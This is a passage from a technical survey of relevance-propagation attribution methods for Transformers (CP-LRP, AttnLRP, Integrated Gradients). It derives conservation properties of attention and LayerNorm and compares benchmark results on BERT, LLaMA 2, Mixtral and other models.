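IG and IH need no changes for a Transformer because they only use derivatives of the whole network. LRP needs its own rule for attention, and early attempts lacked a good one. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used LRP on translation models to measure how much each attention head contributed to the predicted word. It ignored the nonlinear activation functions and stopped at the heads, so the words of the source sentence received no scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) propagated relevance through all the layers and found that the usual rule doubles it at a matrix product, because both factors receive the full amount. In the attention step calculated earlier, the weight and the value would each get 3.

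Chefer and colleagues also found that residual connections can make LRP scores enormous. If two branches contribute 1,000 and −999 to a sum of 1, LRP multiplies the incoming relevance by 1,000 for one branch and by −999 for the other, although the total is still right. They therefore rescale the two branches' total relevances in proportion to their absolute sizes, which gives each branch about half. This also turns the second branch's evidence against the class into evidence for it, much as in the counterexample by Bach and colleagues. Chefer and colleagues then multiply the relevance of the attention weights by gradients, keep only the positive products and combine the layers, so the final heatmap doesn't sum to the class score. Their rule of passing relevance unchanged through the softmax can also be unstable. Achtibat and colleagues tried that rule on a question about Mount Everest and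 got relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

### Gradient × Input as a propagation rule

Ali and colleagues looked for the exact places where relevance goes missing, and they began with the simplest attribution. Take any module of the network, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. Gradient × Input can score both, with $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$, and the chain rule connects the two gradients. Multiplying it by $x_i$ and writing $\partial f/\partial y_j$ as $R(y_j)/y_j$ gives

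$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, R(y_j),$$

with 0/0 counted as 0. This has the form of an LRP rule, so one can compare the total relevance above and below each module. Summing over the inputs gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The inner sum measures how fast $y_j$ changes when all the module's inputs grow by the same percentage. If $y_j$ grows by that percentage too, the inner sum equals $y_j$ and the module conserves relevance. ReLU and linear layers without a bias meet this condition. A product of two inputs violates it, because raising both by 1% raises the product by about 2%, which doubles the relevance. Both conservation failures in a Transformer also come from violating this condition.

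### The surplus in attention

Let $x_i$ be the tokens that a head reads from and $x'_j$ the tokens that form the queries. In BERT these are the same tokens in two roles. Ali and colleagues leave out the value matrix, which they treat as a separate linear layer, and write the head as

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_K W_Q^\top x'_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where the attention weights $p_{ij}$ are the softmax of the matching scores $q_{ij}$.

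Now multiply every $x_i$ by a factor $t$. The matching scores $q_{ij}$ grow by the same factor, so the weights change as well. At $t = 1$ the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j + \sum_i p_{ij}\big(q_{ij} - \mathbb{E}_j[q]\big)\, x_i = y_j + \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x),$$

where the mean and covariance use the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as probabilities. The first term is what conservation requires, and the covariance is extra. Scaling the query tokens $x'_j$ changes the same matching scores and adds the covariance a second time. The result is Proposition 3.1 of the paper:

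$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and tokens that average to zero, but their proof gives the same two covariances without that assumption.

The covariance is zero if the head attends to all tokens equally or if all tokens are identical. Otherwise it is probably not, since the matching scores depend on the tokens. The extra term can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little. In the earlier attention step, the surplus of 0.824 appeared only once because the attention score was an input. If a query and a key had produced that score, each would have received 0.824, and the total would have been 4.648 for an output of 3.

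### The loss in LayerNorm

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is a linear step and conserves relevance. The division by the standard deviation does not. Multiplying the centred numbers $\tilde{x}_i$ by $t$ gives

$$y_i(t) = \frac{t\,\tilde{x}_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x]}},$$

and differentiating at $t = 1$ leads to Proposition 3.2:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

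The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero and is usually tiny. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.000001$, about one millionth of the relevance remains, so a total of 3 shrinks to 0.000003. This is a loss of 99.9999%, not the 99% that Achtibat and colleagues give for these values. It happens because doubling all the inputs of a LayerNorm leaves its output practically unchanged, so the Gradient × Input relevance scores sum to almost zero.

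Individual scores can be large even when their total is near zero. For example, the four numbers $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ have mean 0 and variance 1. If the output depends only on the first normalised number, which has a relevance of 3, Gradient × Input gives the four inputs relevances of 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0, apart from a tiny remainder. The second input looks like strong evidence against the prediction only because it affects the mean and the standard deviation.

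Ali and colleagues define the mean over the tokens of a sequence, whereas BERT's LayerNorm averages over the 768 numbers of one token, but the algebra is the same. BERT also normalises after adding the residual connection, so no relevance can bypass the LayerNorm. For each token, the relevance just below the LayerNorm sums to nearly zero, so the residual branch and the other branch must receive almost exactly opposite totals, such as 2 and −2. Large amounts that cancel can therefore still reach the words.

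### Two rules and their implementation

The repair treats the troublesome factors as constants while computing the explanation. For attention, this is the CP-LRP rule from the earlier calculation, which Ali and colleagues call the AH-rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j).$$

For LayerNorm, they hold the standard deviation fixed. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, and the LN-rule is

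$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac1N)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac1N)}\, R(y_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of values in the mean. In the example with four numbers, the LN-rule gives 2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which sum to 3. The negative score that remains comes from the mean.

Nobody has to program these fractions. The software library PyTorch has a function, `detach()`, that keeps a number's value but tells the program to treat it as a constant when it computes gradients. One rewrites the two formulas as

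$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,[p_{ij}]_{\text{detach}}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\big[\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\big]_{\text{detach}}}$$

and runs ordinary Gradient × Input. The prediction stays exactly the same, and only the gradients change. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this procedure gives the same relevances as the explicit rules. It even has a small numerical advantage, because without a fraction there is no denominator to stabilise.

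Researchers had already used the equivalent of the AH-rule on LSTMs, where a gate multiplies a signal, by assigning all the relevance to the signal. The LN-rule began as a heuristic, but Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by expanding the normalisation around zero instead of the actual input.

Arras and colleagues point out, however, that the 2022 implementation used special rules only in the attention blocks and kept the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. This breaks conservation for a curved function such as GELU. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.841 but Gradient × Input gives 1.083, so the relevance grows by 29%. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, added a rule for GELU and applied the method to RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 classifiers in three sizes each. They also compared explanations of one logit with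 explanations of the difference between two. For a RoBERTa model on two-class film reviews, both versions selected almost the same words (agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The choice between them may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

Once the activations also have their own rule, the detached network is a linear function plus a constant from the biases. Gradient × Input on such a function always sums to the output minus that constant. The method therefore guarantees conservation, and observing it mostly confirms that the `detach()` calls are in the right places.

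### What frozen weights leave out

The AH-rule assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, so it can show which tokens a head took information from, but not why it attended to them. Every token still receives relevance through its value and the residual connections, so the heatmap has no obvious gaps.

Suppose that "not" influences a sentiment model only by changing how much attention a later layer pays to "bad". CP-LRP would then credit that influence entirely to the value vector of "bad". No one knows in advance how often a trained classifier works this way. Achtibat and colleagues argue that ignoring this effect makes the attributions less faithful, and point out that it also prevents the study of individual neurons in the query and key layers. Ali and colleagues defend the rule because it gave better results than plain gradients, both in earlier work on LSTMs and in their own experiments.

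### The conservation plots

Those experiments used text classifiers whose tokenizer and embeddings came from BERT. The classifiers reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. The SST-2 model was much less accurate than the DistilBERT that Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned on similar sentences. The experiments also included a two-layer graph Transformer, which recognised MNIST digits from connected patches of the image with 97.2% accuracy.

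Ali and colleagues plotted each example's output score against the sum of its attributions for SST-2 and MNIST. Perfect conservation would put every point on the diagonal. With both rules, the points lay close to the diagonal on both datasets, but with Gradient × Input they did not, and on MNIST the sums were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

The remaining deviations under LRP were mild. Ali and colleagues suspect that the biases caused them, and the missing rule for activation functions probably contributed too. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods also neglect the contribution of position.

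### Adding and removing words

Relevance scores can sum to the correct total and still rank words poorly, so Ali and colleagues ran two perturbation tests. In the addition test, they started with a text of only unknown-word tokens, restored the real words from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the resulting curve indicates a better ranking. In the removal test, they replaced words with the unknown-word token, starting with those of smallest absolute relevance, and measured the squared change in the logits. Removing irrelevant words should barely change the logits, so a smaller area is better in this test.

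The experiments used seven text datasets: the two sets of film reviews, three of tweets and two of spoken dialogue. The baselines included GAE, a later method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention with gradients. The means in the table cover all seven datasets.

| Method | Addition: IMDB | Addition: SST-2 | Addition: mean | Removal: IMDB | Removal: SST-2 | Removal: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
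| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.553 | 2.16 | 3.97 | 3.83 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.689 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 2.58 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.709 | 0.87 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| AH-rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.77 | 2.02 | 2.22 |
| LN-rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.763 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.770 | 0.65 | 1.56 | 1.76 |

The two rules together gave the best result on every dataset in both tests. On average, the LN-rule alone achieved 89% of the full improvement over Gradient × Input in the addition test and 85% in the removal test. This fits the theory, since LayerNorm destroys nearly all of the total relevance while attention only adds or subtracts some.

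Freezing the attention weights (the AH-rule) helped much less than the LN-rule. Used alone, the AH-rule slightly lowered the IMDB score in the addition test, and in the removal test it did worse than Gradient × Input on two of the seven datasets. Adding it to the LN-rule improved every result, but often only slightly. The published tables give no error ranges, so a difference such as 0.907 against 0.908 on SST-2 is not by itself evidence of an improvement. The AH-rule therefore has weaker experimental support than the LN-rule, and it also prevents the method from tracking relevance through queries and keys.

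Both tests depend only on how the scores rank the words, so they don't show that conservation itself caused the improvement. Multiplying all the scores of a text by the same positive number would correct the total without changing the ranking. The LN-rule must have helped by dividing relevance differently among the words. On MNIST, Gradient × Input violated conservation badly but still scored 0.942 in the addition test, compared with 0.948 for both rules.

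Texts full of unknown-word tokens are also unlike normal training data, the problem Hase and colleagues describe. The baselines did not include IG, so we can't use these results to choose between IG and LRP.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to test whether a public DistilBERT sentiment model treats names differently by gender. They explained the difference between the model's positive and negative logits on SST-2 reviews and collected the relevance of each name. Female and male names had similar distributions. The names that pushed most strongly towards positive were common Western male ones such as "lee" and "barry", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed most strongly towards negative. Using real reviews avoids the artificial sentences of many bias tests, but it gives weaker evidence than exchanging the names and running the model again, because relevance doesn't measure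 how replacing a name would change the output.

These were the leading results in 2022. AttnLRP, which keeps the LN-rule and replaces only the AH-rule, surpassed them in 2024. In a perturbation test on IMDB reviews with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, it scored 2.50 against 1.72 for CP-LRP. Freezing attention still does better in some comparisons. You et al. found that it matches leave-one-out scores on BERT better than AttnLRP does, and Arras et al. found that it outperformed AttnLRP on GPT-2.

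## AttnLRP: passing relevance through attention weights in large language models

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, passes relevance through the weights as well. It also has rules for two parts of newer language models that Ali and colleagues didn't discuss: feed-forward layers that multiply two signals together, and routing networks that choose among several feed-forward layers.

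### One recipe for all the rules

The rules come from a framework called Deep Taylor Decomposition, which replaces each operation with a linear approximation. An operation with outputs $f_j(x)$ becomes

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j,$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at some reference point. The remainder $\tilde b_j$ contains everything that the linear terms miss, including the approximation error. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to its terms:

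$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}\,x_i}{f_j(x)}\, R_j.$$

This leaves two choices for every operation: the reference point, and what happens to the remainder's share of the relevance. The remainder can keep its share, pass it on to the inputs, or drop out of the formula. If the reference point is the actual input and the remainder keeps its share, the recipe is simply Gradient × Input. AttnLRP makes these choices differently from layer to layer:

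| Operation | Rule | Remainder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | ε-rule | Stays with the layer's bias |
| ReLU, GELU, SiLU | Relevance passes unchanged | Goes to the only input |
| Product of $N$ factors | $1/N$ to each factor | Divided equally among the factors |
| Matrix product | ε-rule for the sum, then ½ to each factor | As for products |
| Softmax | $x_i\,(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$ | Stays with the remainder |
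| Division in LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Relevance passes unchanged | Goes to the same input |

The first two rows are standard LRP, and the last is the rule that CP-LRP already used. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. The expansion around zero that justifies the normalisation rule is a very poor approximation. With the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, LayerNorm multiplies numbers close to zero by 1,000, so an input of 1 that produces an output of 1 has a linear term of 1,000 and a remainder of −999. Assigning both to the same input gives the right total, but it would do so for any slope. The rule's good results support it better than the derivation does.

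### Products and matrix products

Expanding the product $x_a x_b$ around the actual input gives two linear terms, each equal to $x_a x_b$, and a remainder of $-x_a x_b$. Splitting the remainder equally between the two factors leaves each with half of the product.

The Shapley value leads to the same rule. It is the average change in the product when a factor is switched from zero to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the factors. The product stays zero until the last factor is switched, so that factor gets all the credit. With two factors, each comes last in one of the two orders and gets half. With $N$ factors, each gets $1/N$.

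The argument depends on zero being the right baseline for both factors. That is questionable for an attention weight, since equal attention scores give a weight of $1/N$ rather than zero. In the attention step calculated earlier, the product was $0.75 \times 4$. If the baseline for the weight is ½, the Shapley method assigns 2.5 to the value and 0.5 to the weight, close to the 2.524 and 0.476 that IG assigned. AttnLRP assigned 1.5 to each.

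In an attention head, the output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$ is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products with the ε-rule and then splits each share in half:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

Each formula, summed over all its entries, gives half the relevance of the outputs, so the two together give all of it. This removes the doubling that Chefer and colleagues found with the ordinary rule. The same formulas apply to the product of queries and keys.

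Arras and colleagues show that the product rule needs only one changed line of code. One replaces $z_a z_b$ with

$$\tfrac12 z_a z_b + \big[\tfrac12 z_a z_b\big]_{\text{detach}}$$

and runs Gradient × Input. The output stays the same, but the gradient is half as large. The softmax needs no change at all, because its rule already is Gradient × Input.

### The softmax rule

Let $x_i$ be the attention scores for one query and $s_j = e^{x_j} / \sum_k e^{x_k}$ the resulting weights. With $\delta_{ij}$ defined as before, the derivative of the softmax is

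$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} = s_j\,(\delta_{ij} - s_i),$$

Inserting this into the recipe, with the actual input as the reference point, cancels the $s_j$ in the denominator. Score $i$ receives $(\delta_{ij} - s_i)\,x_i R_{s_j}$ from weight $j$, and summing over $j$ gives

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big).$$

The bracket compares a position's share of the relevance with its share of the attention. If a position has 50% of the relevance but only 20% of the attention, the bracket is positive, because moving more attention to that position would raise the output. The bracket is negative when the share of the relevance is the smaller of the two. The rule then multiplies the bracket by the score.

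AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the derivative at the actual input, so it has the same saturation problem as Gradient × Input. Suppose one of two positions has a score of 10, the other has a score of 0, and all the relevance belongs to the first. The first position's attention weight is 0.99995, so its score receives only $10 \times 0.00005$, or about 0.0005, of each unit of relevance, even though that score is why the head attends to the position. Achtibat and colleagues consider this harmless inside attention, because the value path still carries its half of the relevance. The softmax that turns the final logits into probabilities has no second path, so they suggest raising its temperature, which flattens the distribution, before explaining a probability.

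### How much relevance the softmax absorbs

Summing the rule over all the scores shows what remains of the relevance below the softmax:

$$\sum_i R_{x_i} = R\,\Big(\sum_i \frac{R_{s_i}}{R}\,x_i - \sum_i s_i x_i\Big), \qquad R = \sum_j R_{s_j}.$$

The total relevance is multiplied by the difference between two average scores, one weighted by relevance and the other by attention. This difference need not be 1, or even lie between 0 and 1. If all the scores are equal, it is zero and all the relevance goes to the remainder. That seems reasonable, because a head that attends equally to all positions does not select among them.

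In other cases the word "absorb" is misleading. Take two positions with scores 0 and $\ln 9 = 2.197$, which give weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and values 30 and 0. The output is $0.1 \times 30 = 3$. The product rule gives 1.5 to the first value and 1.5 to the first weight. The softmax rule then gives the second score

$$2.197 \times (0 - 0.9 \times 1.5) = -2.97.$$

The sign is right, because the second position takes attention away from the only position that contributes. But the features now sum to $1.5 - 2.97 = -1.47$ for an output of 3, which leaves a remainder of 4.47. A reader who adds up the heatmap would conclude that the evidence was against the output, even though the output is positive.

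Achtibat and colleagues count the remainder's share as preserved, like that of an ordinary bias. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *AttnLRP*, write that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP to investigate language model errors and describes the method as relaxing strict conservation.

Arras and colleagues recommend checking an LRP program by setting all of the model's biases to zero, since the input relevances should then add up to the logit exactly. Unlike an ordinary bias, the softmax's remainder can't be set to zero, so AttnLRP as a whole can't pass this check. Its matrix-product rule conserves relevance, but the complete method doesn't conserve it when summed over the inputs.

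*Revisiting LRP* points out a different gap in the many models that add a position vector to each word embedding. If one divides the relevance of the sum between the two but shows only the word's part, the position's part is missing from the total, and the paper proves that this breaks conservation. Scoring the sum as a single feature, as Ali and colleagues did, avoids the gap. LLaMA instead encodes position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. AttnLRP treats these rotations as fixed, while *Revisiting LRP* gives them half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys. For its final heatmaps, *Revisiting LRP* adds up only the positive contributions, so the heatmaps don't sum to the logit either.

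### Why strict conservation makes the scores explode

In the earlier attention step, dividing the remainder's share equally among the scores gave relevance to a score of zero, so the layer below had to divide by zero.

A score that is merely small causes the same trouble. Suppose two products of query and key entries, 2.00 and −1.99, add up to a score of 0.01, and the score has received a relevance of 0.5. The ε-rule gives the products

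$$\frac{2.00}{0.01} \times 0.5 = 100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-1.99}{0.01} \times 0.5 = -99.5.$$

These still sum to 0.5, so the rule conserves relevance even though the individual numbers grow 200-fold. Under AttnLRP, the score's relevance is the score times the bracket in the softmax rule. If the bracket is 0.5, the score receives 0.005 and the products receive 1.00 and −0.995. A small score always has a small relevance, so dividing by the score does not inflate the products' relevance.

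The growth can repeat in every layer. LLaMA 2-7b has 32 layers, so an average growth factor of three per layer would be enough to reach $10^{15}$. In the Mount Everest example from the previous section, Achtibat and colleagues got relevances of that size both when they passed relevance unchanged through the softmax and when they divided the remainder equally. The heatmaps looked like random noise. They publish this comparison for a single question, but they also saw instabilities in preliminary experiments.

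A third option is to omit the remainder and divide by the sum of the linear terms, but this can reverse signs. In the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the linear terms of the first weight sum to −0.198, so the second score would receive +1.5, as if it had supported the output.

Any LRP rule that attributes relevance to the attention scores therefore cannot give both exact sums and usable numbers. IG avoids this problem because it does not require a separate total for each layer.

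### The tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on four language tasks. For sentiment, they added a linear layer to a frozen LLaMA 2-7b and trained only that layer on IMDB film reviews, which gave 93% accuracy. For next-word prediction, they gave the unchanged LLaMA 2-7b 512 tokens of context from Wikipedia articles. Both tests used 4,000 texts.

The other two tasks used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which people have marked the answers. The models were Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b. In Mixtral, a routing network selects a few feed-forward networks for each token and weights their outputs with a softmax.

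On the LLaMA tasks the measure is a deletion test in both orders. The researchers set the embeddings of the tokens to zero one at a time, recorded the logit $f$ after each step and averaged it over the $N$ steps:

$$\Delta A = \frac1N \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least relevant first}}\big) - \frac1N \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most relevant first}}\big).$$

With a good ranking, the logit stays high for a long time in the first sum and falls quickly in the second. A random ranking scores about zero. The score is in logit units, so a 10 on Wikipedia isn't comparable with a 2 on IMDB.

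For SQuAD, top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies inside the marked answer. The overlap, in brackets in the table, is the number of tokens that are both marked and positively attributed, divided by the number that are either. Achtibat and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly. They describe both measures as tests of plausibility, because a model may also rely on words outside the marked answer.

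| Method | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
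| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

The standard errors are about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia, so AttnLRP's lead on these datasets isn't due to chance. Its lead was less clear on SQuAD. GAE matched its top-1 accuracy on Flan-T5-XL. On Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time in the attention scores, had a better overlap than AttnLRP (0.83 against 0.72).

The appendix gives the results for the two deletion orders separately. On IMDB, when the most relevant tokens were deleted first, the average logit was −1.38 for AttnLRP, −1.29 for IG and −1.22 for CP-LRP, so IG was slightly better than CP-LRP at finding the words that supported the prediction. When the least relevant tokens were deleted first, IG did worst, with an average logit of −0.06, compared with 0.50 for CP-LRP and 1.12 for AttnLRP. IG apparently ranked too many useful words near the bottom.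 On Wikipedia, IG was the weakest of the three in both orders.

### Integrated Gradients with 20 steps

These results are weak evidence against IG as a method, because Achtibat and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, although they tuned the settings of four other methods. The default was 20 steps, the lowest number in the range that Sundararajan and colleagues had found sufficient for most of their much smaller networks. Achtibat and colleagues don't name the baseline, which was probably an all-zero embedding. They also report no completeness residual, so readers can't tell how close these attributions were to those that IG defines.

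On Flan-T5-XL, Gradient × Input found the answer in 60% of cases and IG in 10%, which suggests that something went wrong. According to the paper's formula, the last of IG's 20 points is the input itself, where IG uses the same gradient as Gradient × Input. The other 19 points must have made the ranking much worse.

Normalisation is a possible cause. All three models apply RMSNorm at the start of each block. Halfway to a zero baseline the embeddings are half as long, but RMSNorm restores them to their usual length, so the first attention layer receives almost the same input along nearly the whole path. The change comes very close to the baseline. A version with a single number shows how severe this can be:

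$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

The output rises from 0 to almost exactly 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but nearly all of the rise occurs in the first hundredth of the path. IG gives an attribution of 0.0005 with 20 evenly spaced right endpoints and about 0.51 with 1,000 steps. This underestimate is probably smaller in a real model, because the embedding also travels along the residual connection without normalisation. Its size depends on the norm of the embeddings relative to $\epsilon$. Checking the completeness residual would have revealed the error, and using a real token's embedding as the baseline would largely avoid it.

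The zero baseline was fair in at least one respect: the deletion test also replaced tokens with zero embeddings, so IG and the test would have used the same reference point. More steps might not have helped, since in Enguehard's tests on BERT the ranking barely improved between 50 and 250 steps. Changing the baseline helped far more in those tests.

Arras and colleagues left IG out of their comparison, partly because, in their view, users have no criterion for choosing its settings when the true attributions are unknown. That objection is fair for the baseline, but users can choose the number of steps by checking the completeness residual.

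*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with the same measure on models that recognise cell types from gene activity. Two of these models are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
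| IG | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| LRP, frozen attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |

On Pythia, IG came close to both LRP variants. On Gemma2 it was hardly better than random, and on scGPT it was much worse. Nobody has yet shown how much a better baseline and enough integration steps would improve the two weaker results.

### Which rules produced the gain

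The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is more reliable, because neither needs a number of steps or a user-supplied baseline and both use the same rules for linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues also replaced the CP-LRP rules one group at a time:

| Rules from AttnLRP | IMDB | Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
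| Attention and gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| All, including routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Only about half of the improvement on LLaMA came from the attention rules. The rest came from the feed-forward layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity similar to GELU. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. The CP-LRP baseline gave everything to $W_2 x$ and treated the SiLU factor as a constant. On Mixtral, more than half of the gain came from the gated layers and the routing network.

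Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP to these layers by analogy with its rule for attention. The comparison fairly tests the general idea of freezing one factor, but part of CP-LRP's poor result on Mixtral reflects a rule that Ali and colleagues never proposed. On Flan-T5-XL, which Achtibat and colleagues describe without gates or routing, AttnLRP's advantage was only three or four percentage points.

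Later results also show smaller differences. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got a better score with frozen attention weights on Gemma2. In another model, which predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, switching between the two attention rules barely changed the ranking of the genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the analysis.

Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 60 mistakes, mostly by Qwen3 models. They attributed the logit difference between the wrong token and a better alternative to the input tokens, then masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong one. On average, this required masking 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. In one case, a model was told to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it used a comma. Both LRP methods highlighted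 the words that prohibited commas, while the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Tan and colleagues conclude that either LRP method would have served their purpose.

AttnLRP is the better default for models with gates or routing, because the alternative has to leave out more of the computation. The evidence is mixed for attention alone. You et al. object that AttnLRP's product rules make the result depend on how a network is written.

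### Relevance for individual neurons

One backward pass of AttnLRP also provides the scores of the internal neurons, whereas deletion methods would need separate runs for each layer.

Achtibat and colleagues used the neuron scores to change the output of Phi-1.5, a small language model. They focused on the neurons after the nonlinearity in its feed-forward layers. Each of these neurons has a fixed vector of output weights, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the token's hidden state. Comparing this vector with the model's output vocabulary shows which words the neuron promotes.

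The model completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When AttnLRP ranked the neurons by their relevance for that word, neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. The researchers searched Wikipedia summaries for the sentences that activated this neuron most and applied AttnLRP to its activation, which highlighted words about cold weather. They also found that the neuron promotes words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". For the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", which the model completed with "sweets", the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about candy and temptation.

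They then switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the candy neuron. The model now wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responds to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

The experiment shows that these neurons can influence the output in the direction their interpretation suggests. It is weaker evidence that AttnLRP ranks neurons well, because a neuron whose output weights promote words about candy will push the model towards candy if amplified enough, whichever method found it. A stricter test, which Achtibat and colleagues don't report, would switch off the top-ranked neurons for many prompts and compare the effect with that of switching off neurons chosen at random or by Gradient × Input. The neurons also lie in feed-forward layers, so CP-LRP could have ranked them too, and the experiment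 doesn't use the query and key scores that only AttnLRP provides.

The example does show why finer scores can be useful. A token heatmap for the first prompt could at most show that "ice" or "bear" mattered. The neuron scores suggest that the model represented coldness on the way to "Arctic", and they identify where one can intervene. But they take more work to interpret. Phi-1.5 has 8,192 such neurons in each of its 24 layers, and the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may make its role look clearer than it is at ordinary levels of activation. Achtibat and colleagues leave how cleanly neurons separate concepts to future work.

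Tan and colleagues worked at a level between tokens and neurons, summing the relevance over each token's hidden state and tracing how it moved from layer to layer. Human annotators judged that the input tokens' scores alone explained 34 of 57 mistakes from three benchmarks. For the other 23 they needed the hidden states, and some mistakes remained unexplained. In one mathematics problem, most of the relevance for the wrong answer came from the marker at the start of the text and hardly any from the reasoning in the prompt. Judging such maps is partly subjective. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether an attribution explained the mistake. After the discussion, they repeated the check on one benchmark and agreed in 88% of cases.

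## Image classification with Vision Transformers

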